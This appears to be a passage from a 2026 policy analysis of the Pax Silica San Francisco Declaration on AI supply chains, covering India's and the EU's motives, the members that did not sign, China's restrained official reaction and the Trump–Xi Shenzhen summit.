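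Above all, India lacks the computing power to train and run large AI models. Its government offers cheap access to computing, but the chips come from Nvidia and Google. In January 2025 the Biden administration put India in the middle tier of its AI Diffusion Rule, so Indian buyers needed licences for advanced chips. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May. Pax Silica went further by offering trusted partners access to the full range of American AI technology, with no licensing requirement so far.

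India could therefore hope that membership would keep it out of the middle tier if Washington drew up another such list. It could also hope to sell more of the backup power systems and switchgear that large data centres need. Indian companies are among the world's top ten suppliers of this equipment.

Bhandari doubts Washington can take India for granted. India will probably keep hedging against a crippling dependence on American technology, and would want assurances that Washington won't arbitrarily withdraw technology it has supplied. If New Delhi does exclude Chinese companies from its AI supply chains, Bhandari expects it to do so for its own reasons, as it did when it kept Huawei at a distance from its telephone networks. Indian companies may meanwhile keep buying cheap Chinese hardware.

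Bhandari welcomes Pax Silica as a start on supply chains that can counter China's, and many Indian officials probably agree, so India is not neutral. But in February India was mostly seeking benefits that only the United States could provide.

Indian officials seem to have left others to describe the November signing. The news agency ANI relied on the State Department's release, and Open Magazine on the Financial Times. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), which carried a report by the Indian agency PTI, placed the agreement "amid competition with China" in its subheading.

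The silence of India's ministers is only mild evidence that India wanted something other than credit for joining a front against China. A government that wanted that credit would normally have a minister claim it publicly, but ministers also say nothing about many minor diplomatic texts.

### The European signatures that Helberg expected

Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission do not appear to have signed by early December, although Helberg had expected them to within a week. On 25 November a commentary in China's Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*, still described the signatories as the United States and nine others.

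The evidence is not conclusive, because a commentator attacking the original ceremony had no particular reason to update the count, and an unpublicized signature by a Swedish or Dutch official might not have made the news abroad.

Guancha reported that EU member states did not let the Commission open negotiations with Washington until 11 November, so it had little time to get authority to sign at the ceremony. Neither the Commission nor the three governments seem to have given a reason for the delay after that.

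A week was optimistic because the EU had needed about three months to join Pax Silica. On 27 March 2026, national representatives failed to approve opening talks because France would have voted against it, according to Agence Europe's *France requests more time to authorise European Commission*. French diplomats replied in Agence Europe's *France disputes that it is only EU country behind postponement* (2026) that seven other countries had also asked for clarification and challenged Washington's refusal to negotiate.

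The ambassadors finally approved membership on 3 June, without discussion, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US ‘Pax silica’ initiative* (2026). A senior Commission official then flew to the United States to sign on 23 June, according to Adnkronos' *EU, ‘Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today’* (2026). The formalities took 20 days even after the dispute was settled. Twenty days from 11 November would be 1 December, and in November the member states had approved only negotiations.

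Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands could have gone ahead alone, as Sweden did when it signed the founding declaration three months before the EU. But the Commission had urged governments to join as a bloc, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*, and the three may have decided to wait for the Commission this time.

The EU and the Netherlands had both joined by the end of June 2026, so their delay was not a refusal. Early that year, Science Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* had presented the EU's absence as further evidence of a transatlantic rift and singled out the Dutch for not having signed.

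### What the Europeans wanted from Washington

The European Commission was explicit in June that it would seek confirmation that the United States guaranteed the EU access to advanced chips without export restrictions, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission to have EU join US*. The Commission also stressed that membership left the EU free to make its own rules. In public, it also promised new opportunities for European business.

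Much of the anxiety behind these terms was about dependence on the United States. The Biden rule that had restricted India also sorted EU members into different tiers, and officials in Brussels feared that unequal access to chips would disrupt the single market. In June 2026, the Trump administration blocked non-Americans from using some of the most advanced American AI models. Euronews (2026) reported that this confirmed an old European fear that Washington could cut off access to critical technology at will.

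The European Commission and France both feared what Washington could do to Europe and tried to limit it, but they drew opposite conclusions. The Commission wanted a promise of access, while France, the loudest sceptic, called Pax Silica an attempt to colonise Europe. A week after the EU joined, while a delegation was in the United States to plan a wider technology dialogue, a Commission official told Axios that European legislation was not up for negotiation.

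The November text revived the argument. Euronews described the text as an American attempt to turn Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact. Guancha reported that the governments that complained about its vague definitions worried Washington could use them to push Europe into new restrictions. These governments objected to the discretion the text gave Washington, and Beijing would have been wrong to read their complaint as sympathy with China.

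### The fifteen members that did not sign

Of Pax Silica's 25 signatories, these 15 did not sign in San Francisco:

| Group | Members that did not sign on 15 November |
|---|---|
| Expected to sign within days | Germany, Netherlands, Sweden, European Union |
| Other Europeans | Finland, Greece, Italy, Norway |
| Latin America | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama |
| Asia | Kazakhstan, Philippines |

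Taiwan did not sign either. It had endorsed the principles of the founding declaration in a separate joint statement, according to Startmag's *All about Pax Silica*.

The 11 members outside the first row do not seem to have given reasons for not signing. All 15 absentees had joined Pax Silica later than the ten who signed, so Helberg may not have invited them to a retreat for founders. But joining late did not disqualify a member from signing, since he was ready to accept signatures from Germany and the Netherlands, which had joined only in June.

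The Philippines may have put off signing another Pax Silica document because of protests at home against its proposed Pax Silica hub. Demonstrators gathered outside the American embassy in Manila in August, and by November, according to Maxwell, tens of thousands of people had joined the protests. The government does not appear to have given them as a reason for not signing.

Panama's absence is harder to explain, because Washington wants to start its cargo-verification project there and ports are among the first things the signatories agreed to protect.

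Ten signatures out of 25 is a low number if Helberg wanted to impress Xi with the size of an American coalition. Either he was not trying to collect as many as possible before the summit or he could not get them in time.

### Containing China or gaining access

The argument that the declaration created a front against China rests largely on its text and on American officials' behaviour. The partners accepted wording that fits China better than any other country, and they must have known how reporters would describe it. In August the State Department had drafted a letter to tell partners to choose between the American coalition and Beijing's.

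Some signatories also had their own reasons to want protection from China. Japan had suffered badly from Chinese limits on rare earths, so a coalition to secure minerals was useful to it even if the United States offered nothing else.

During 2026, the Emirati, Korean and European governments discussed AI supply chains mostly in terms of investment, access to chips and who would set the rules. None of the nine partners appears to have announced a new restriction on China when it signed. South Korea, India, the Emirates and the EU were probably seeking mostly access and influence, while Japan had a stronger interest in restraining China. A government could easily have both motives, or accept some anti-Chinese wording to keep good relations with Washington.

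Signing did not seem to bring the partners much access, which counts against the explanation that they signed to get it. The Commerce Department's new chip rule applied even to Singapore, a founding member. The partners may have hoped for better treatment without any firm promise of it.

A simple inequality shows how much Beijing could learn from a partner's signature. Let *B* be what the partner expects to gain from pleasing Washington, *R* what it gains from restraining China, and *k* the Chinese retaliation it expects. It signs if

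*B* + *R* > *k*

Beijing can see that a government signed, but not the terms behind its decision. If *B* is larger than *k*, a government will sign even if it has no wish to restrain China (*R* = 0). For South Korea, *B* was potentially very large because its companies depend on American customers, and *k* was fairly small because the text was so mild. So although Seoul risked more than Washington by signing, Beijing could learn little from its signature about its willingness to confront China.

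The two motives called for different Chinese responses. If the partners had joined a front against China, Beijing should have expected a common control list and joint restrictions, whatever Trump agreed to in Shenzhen. It would then have had some reason to threaten the most exposed members, such as South Korea, before the working groups began work.

If the partners mainly wanted chips and influence, Chinese threats would have been a mistake, because they would have given those governments a reason to restrain China that they didn't have before. Beijing would have done better to keep exporting minerals and wait for Washington to disappoint its partners. It could also have assumed that the signatures gave Trump little bargaining power, since a government that signs in the hope of getting American chips has not agreed to follow him into another trade war. South Korea, with factories in China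 and customers in America, would probably have been relieved if he struck a deal.

China would still have had a longer-term problem if it had been patient. If a Korean battery maker finds another source of graphite because it no longer trusts Chinese export licences, it will buy less from China, whatever the South Korean government wanted from the declaration.

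## China's response and the Shenzhen summit of 19 November

China made its first official comment on the declaration in response to a reporter's questions. On the afternoon of Monday 16 November, when it was still Sunday night in San Francisco, a Bloomberg journalist asked Mao Ning, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, whether the agreement would affect the coming meeting between Xi and Trump and whether China would bring it up there.

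Mao answered neither question. She replied that AI was "a shared asset of humanity" and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form "exclusive groupings", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026*. Her only comment on the meeting was that the two sides were "in communication". She did not name the United States, Pax Silica or any other signatory.

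Her words in Chinese were a little sharper. *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster CCTV carried on the business news site Yicai, quotes her objecting to "closed, exclusive small circles". Chinese diplomats have used "small circles" for years to criticise American-led groups. CCTV included the question about whether the declaration would affect the summit but left out the one about whether China would raise it.

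Chinese state outlets asked five of the seven questions at that press conference, about the three-way summit with Russia, Chinese envoys in the Middle East and Japan's use of biological weapons in the Second World War. These outlets often ask about things the ministry wants to discuss. None of them asked about the declaration, which Japan had just signed, so the ministry was apparently not keen to publicise it.

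Mao's reply shows that the ministry understood the declaration as an attempt to shut China out, as the Korean reporters had. Her answer reveals less about the summit, because Bloomberg had connected it to the declaration and she addressed the two separately. An official could have done that because they saw no connection, or because they felt under pressure and didn't want to admit it three days before Xi met Trump.

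### A mild reaction by Beijing's standards

The Foreign Ministry had been firmer in August, after Reuters revealed that the State Department had drafted a letter telling partners to choose between the American and Chinese AI coalitions. Asked about the letter, spokesman Lin Jian said China "firmly opposes" taking sides and "camp-based confrontation" on AI. He added that every country had the right to choose its own partners, as reported in Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026).

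State media went further than Lin. In the Global Times article *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble*, Qi and Yin (2026) described the American demand as coercive and predicted that it would fail. The newspaper had also warned the European Union that it would lose its independence in AI if it joined Pax Silica.

| Date | What prompted the comment | Official wording | Criticises the United States by name? |
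|---|---|---|---|
| 19 August | Draft letter telling partners to choose sides | China "firmly opposes" camp-based confrontation | Not in the remarks Xinhua reported |
| 12 November | Spying allegations around Nvidia | The United States should "stop fabricating" spy stories | Yes |
| 16 November | San Francisco Declaration | There should be no "exclusive groupings" | No |

Four days before her restrained comments of 16 November, Mao was blunt when a BBC reporter asked whether the Nvidia scandal would damage relations before the leaders met. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 12, 2026* records her accusing Washington of using the spy story as a pretext for technology restrictions. The approaching summit might explain her later restraint, but the ministry was still willing to criticise the United States in public that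 week, at least in response to an accusation of spying.

The declaration's content is probably a better explanation. The August letter threatened the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Xi had launched in July. According to China Economic Review's *US to tell partners to pick side in AI race* (2026), Washington was preparing to exclude any country that joined the organisation from the American coalition, and Kazakhstan, a potential source of critical minerals, already belonged to both. The San Francisco Declaration contained no request to leave a Chinese organisation or stop selling anything to China, so Beijing had less to object to.

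### The argument in Science and Technology Daily

A fuller response appeared on 24 November, five days after the summit, in the newspaper of China's science ministry. Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* was in English and therefore mainly for foreign readers. It makes roughly this case:

1. AI depends on an international division of labour, with algorithms from North America, manufacturing in East Asia, expertise in governance from Europe and uses in emerging markets.
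2. The market created this division, and governments can't easily undo it.
3. Forcing China out would raise costs, slow development and deprive foreign companies of Chinese customers.
4. American restrictions have already backfired, because they helped Chinese chipmakers grow and weakened Nvidia's position in China.
5. Many middle-sized countries refuse to choose sides on AI and join everything, so an exclusive bloc won't hold.

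The third point is the strongest. Losing Chinese customers would hurt a Korean or Japanese company, and the declaration offers no compensation. But the signatories had not agreed to give up any customers. The fourth point has the same weakness, since it concerns export controls and the declaration imposes none.

The first point helps Beijing less than the writers seem to think, because the United States, Japan, South Korea, Britain and India can supply most of what is on that list. China's most obvious contribution is refined minerals, which the coalition would struggle to replace, but the commentary never mentions them. Perhaps the writers thought that boasting about rare earths would sound like a threat and prove the signatories' point about dependence.

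The commentary also calls the declaration's principles feeble, quoting the Elcano Royal Institute's remark that Pax Silica still lacked "an implementation mechanism". Elcano wrote that about the founding text in January, ten months before ten governments proposed five working groups. The groups may achieve very little, but they are at least the start of a mechanism. If the declaration is feeble, it can hardly also be a serious danger to the world's supply chains.

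The next day, Science and Technology Daily condensed the same argument into a short video commentary with stronger language, accusing the signatories of "blockading" the AI supply chain.

Neither commentary connects the signing with the Shenzhen summit. The editors may have waited to publish until Trump had left, though Guancha had attacked the declaration earlier. A commentary nine days after the signing also suggests that nobody in Beijing thought the matter urgent.

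### No visible retaliation

China had apparently taken no measures against the declaration by early December. It could have threatened to withhold minerals from a signatory, as it has done to Japan, or blacklisted companies from the ten countries. The rare earth shortage that American negotiators complained about began long before the signing, so it was not a response to the declaration.

China's relations with South Korea, one of the signatories most exposed to Chinese pressure, seemed to be improving. South Korea's foreign minister, Cho Hyun, was due in China on 13 and 14 November, immediately before the signing. Around the same time, The Korea Herald reported progress towards easing China's unofficial restrictions on Korean entertainment.

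The lack of retaliation before 19 November means little, because Beijing wanted a successful summit and had good reason to wait. The two weeks after the summit are more informative, although China still had reasons to be patient, since Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 in mid-December and the trade truce was to expire on 10 January. A later response would be hard to attribute to the San Francisco Declaration, because Beijing would be more likely to blame the new American chip rule.

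### What the leaders had agreed on AI in September

At the Washington summit in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News. CBS concluded that the summit had produced no major breakthrough. These earlier agreements are the baseline for judging whether the declaration affected the Shenzhen talks.

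Some accounts of September therefore emphasise an AI safety agreement and others the lack of results, but they are compatible. If an AI agent run by a company in one country broke into a power network in the other, for example, a channel for incidents could help officials find out quickly whether anyone had ordered it. But it would not limit what either country could build, sell or use. Analysts quoted by CBS and the Associated Press valued the September agreements mainly because they set up working groups that might stop disputes from escalating.

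An agreement to create a channel also doesn't mean that the channel is operating. In September the White House announced that the new US–China Board of Trade had begun operating that week, but Ng reported that China's commerce ministry dated the board's first meeting to 13 November, seven weeks later. The AI channel may have been equally slow to start.

Neither Xinhua's reports on Shenzhen nor Bessent's reported remarks afterwards mention the round of AI dialogue planned for November.

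### Minimum guardrails and military decisions

Trump and Xi talked for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had discussed superintelligence and agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails". Asked what "minimum" meant, he said they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance.

A government gives up almost nothing by accepting an undefined guardrail, and the same is true of the San Francisco Declaration's general criteria. The two sides may have had no definition ready because the White House had said AI would not be on the agenda.

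At the APEC leaders' meeting that day, Trump also opposed global rules that could constrain AI, as EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He could oppose rules written by an international body and still want a few agreed with Xi, but his speech makes it unlikely that he had privately accepted anything demanding.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific result the next day, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He called this one of the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, quotes him describing the agreement first in terms of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions".

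A drone that picks its own target and fires without approval would break the agreement if it covers every military decision. If it covers only major operations, the two armed forces could use such drones in combat as long as an officer had ordered the attack. Neither government appears to have published a text that makes clear which the leaders meant.

The idea had a partial precedent in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version extends this to conventional forces, so it would be an advance if China confirmed it.

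So far China has confirmed only a vaguer principle. In Xinhua's English report, Xi said the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. He did not mention the armed forces, and Xinhua did not present this as an agreement. Bessent may have overstated a broad exchange, or Chinese officials may have preferred not to publicize a limit on their own military.

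On 20 November Trump was still talking about safeguards the two countries could establish together. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (Shen and Wang, 2026), a Global Times article, also quotes him as saying "Whoever wins SI wins". Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist interviewed for the article, thought Washington wanted to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological lead, which seems a fair description of Trump's position.

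If Bessent is right, the Shenzhen summit went a little further on AI than the September meeting in Washington. But its AI results concerned how the two powers use systems they already have, not who can obtain the technology. A promise by Japan or Qatar to protect chipmaking equipment seems unlikely to have persuaded Xi to keep officers involved in military decisions, since he had his own reasons to want that.

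### Trade and the truce

The leaders settled very little on trade. Bessent called their discussion "robust" but gave no specific results. American officials had said before the trip that they would not announce agreements from the Board of Trade, so the lack of agreements does not suggest the meeting went badly.

The main unfinished item was the reciprocal tariff cuts from September, $30 billion on each side, which some reports add together and give as $60 billion. Trump also asked Xi to buy more from American farmers, which a consultant quoted by Ng thought was easier to agree on than chips or AI. BigGo reported no breakthrough on rare earths.

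BigGo reported that the leaders had agreed to maintain the truce, while Reuters reported that they would probably leave its fate to their December meeting at the G20 in Miami. The reports are consistent if the leaders agreed to respect the truce until it expired but did not extend it.

Chip policy did not loosen. Bessent said Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip that Chinese companies could buy under licence, and that they had ordered few. He also said Jensen Huang's case had not come up in the meeting.

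### How each side described the meeting

Xinhua's Chinese report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), is longer than its English one and more revealing about AI. It paraphrases Trump as proposing closer cooperation in farm products, energy and "super intelligence", a line the English report omits. Xinhua was evidently willing to use the administration's term in its paraphrase.

American officials gave their account mostly in interviews and a press conference. The White House's *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America’s Security* (2026) presents the whole trip, which included the Philippines, mainly as an economic success.

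| Subject | Xinhua's reports | Trump's and Bessent's reported remarks |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Xi wants cooperation on safety and AI under human control | Undefined "minimum guardrails", and humans involved in military decisions |
| Trade | Both sides should address each other's concerns | More farm purchases wanted, but no specific results |
| Chips | Not mentioned | Limits stay in place |
| Taiwan | Trump says the United States does not support independence | Not a main theme |
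| Overall relationship | An action plan for "strategic stability" | Warm personal relations, with continued competition over AI |
| San Francisco Declaration | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The action plan is the only agreement that Xinhua attributes to both governments, and Xinhua gives no details of it. Xi described the relationship the plan is meant to build as one of "respect, fairness and reciprocity". The Trump administration often uses the last two terms about trade, and both ideas appear in the title of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), published after the September summit. Chinese officials evidently saw some advantage in using them.

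Xinhua's reports don't mention the declaration, but they also omit the new chip rule, which was a far bigger grievance, so little can be inferred from the declaration's absence. Chinese reports on Xi's meetings with Biden in 2023 and 2024 had included complaints about American technology restrictions. This time the editors seem to have left out nearly everything awkward except Taiwan. Xi called for the two countries to manage differences they could not yet resolve, which could cover the declaration, the chip rule or almost any other dispute.

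### The declaration with Putin

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also met that day, in the first three-way meeting of the Chinese, Russian and American presidents. Their statement, which Xinhua published as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. Its four short points cover reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined oil, limits on the International Criminal Court and the need to avoid nuclear war.

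Chinese state media and the Kremlin published the statement before the White House released anything, according to AFP's *China, US, Russia leaders issue 'peace declaration' after summit* (2026). Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) suggested that the meeting might be a turning point in world history or a soon-forgotten photo opportunity. Either way, the meeting set a cordial tone. The statement was also an odd one for a president to issue if he was rallying allies against China, since Britain, Japan, Australia and South Korea all belong to the court it criticises.

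### Helpful, ignored or harmful

The declaration could have strengthened Trump's position in Shenzhen, made no difference or soured the talks. These would have left somewhat different traces.

| Possible effect | What one would expect to see | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| It strengthened the US position | New Chinese concessions, especially on minerals, or American officials crediting their partners | No reported breakthrough on rare earths, and no credit to the partners in the officials' reported remarks |
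| The leaders ignored it | Silence about it, and talks that carried on from September | Both |
| It soured the talks | A cold reception, Chinese complaints, cancelled meetings or retaliation | A warm reception, a new action plan and no visible retaliation |

The case that the declaration helped Trump is weak. Greer was still demanding more rare earths the day after the summit, and the tariff cuts were unfinished. Trump did keep the limits on chips, but the Nvidia scandal had already made it politically dangerous to relax them, so this is little evidence that the declaration stopped him from making concessions.

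Trump also did little in the following days to make the coalition look attractive. According to Shen and Wang, he said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres overseas. If he meant it literally, he had withdrawn one of the main benefits that partners such as India had hoped for, and Beijing would have had less reason to worry that they would stay loyal to the coalition.

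There is little evidence that the declaration harmed the talks. Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to Ng. He was returning a courtesy that Trump had shown him in September, so officials had probably planned the greeting well before the signing. But they could have cancelled it if the declaration had seriously offended them, and they went ahead even after the chip rule came out.

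That leaves the second possibility, which fits best. How much better depends on which evidence one uses. With three hypotheses, Bayes' rule becomes

P(*H*ᵢ | *E*) = P(*H*ᵢ) × P(*E* | *H*ᵢ) / the sum of the same product over all three

Suppose a reader considers three possibilities equally likely: the leaders ignored the declaration, it helped Trump, or it soured the talks. She expects public silence about it 90% of the time in the first case, 60% in the second and 50% in the third. Silence alone would then raise the probability that the leaders ignored it from 33% to only 45%, because politicians have reasons to keep quiet in all three cases.

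Now suppose she also thinks that a warm meeting with no new concession on minerals had a 60% chance if the leaders ignored the declaration, and a 20% chance under each of the other possibilities. The probability that they ignored it then rises to 71%. These numbers are only illustrative, and the second increase is a little too large because a host who wants a friendly summit will be both warm and silent. Still, what happened at the summit is better evidence than the declaration's absence from the official accounts.

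Even at 71%, a private conversation would still be quite possible. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, and He Lifeng, its chief trade negotiator, were both at the meeting, and either could have complained about the San Francisco Declaration to an American counterpart. After such a friendly summit, neither government would have had much reason to publicise the complaint.
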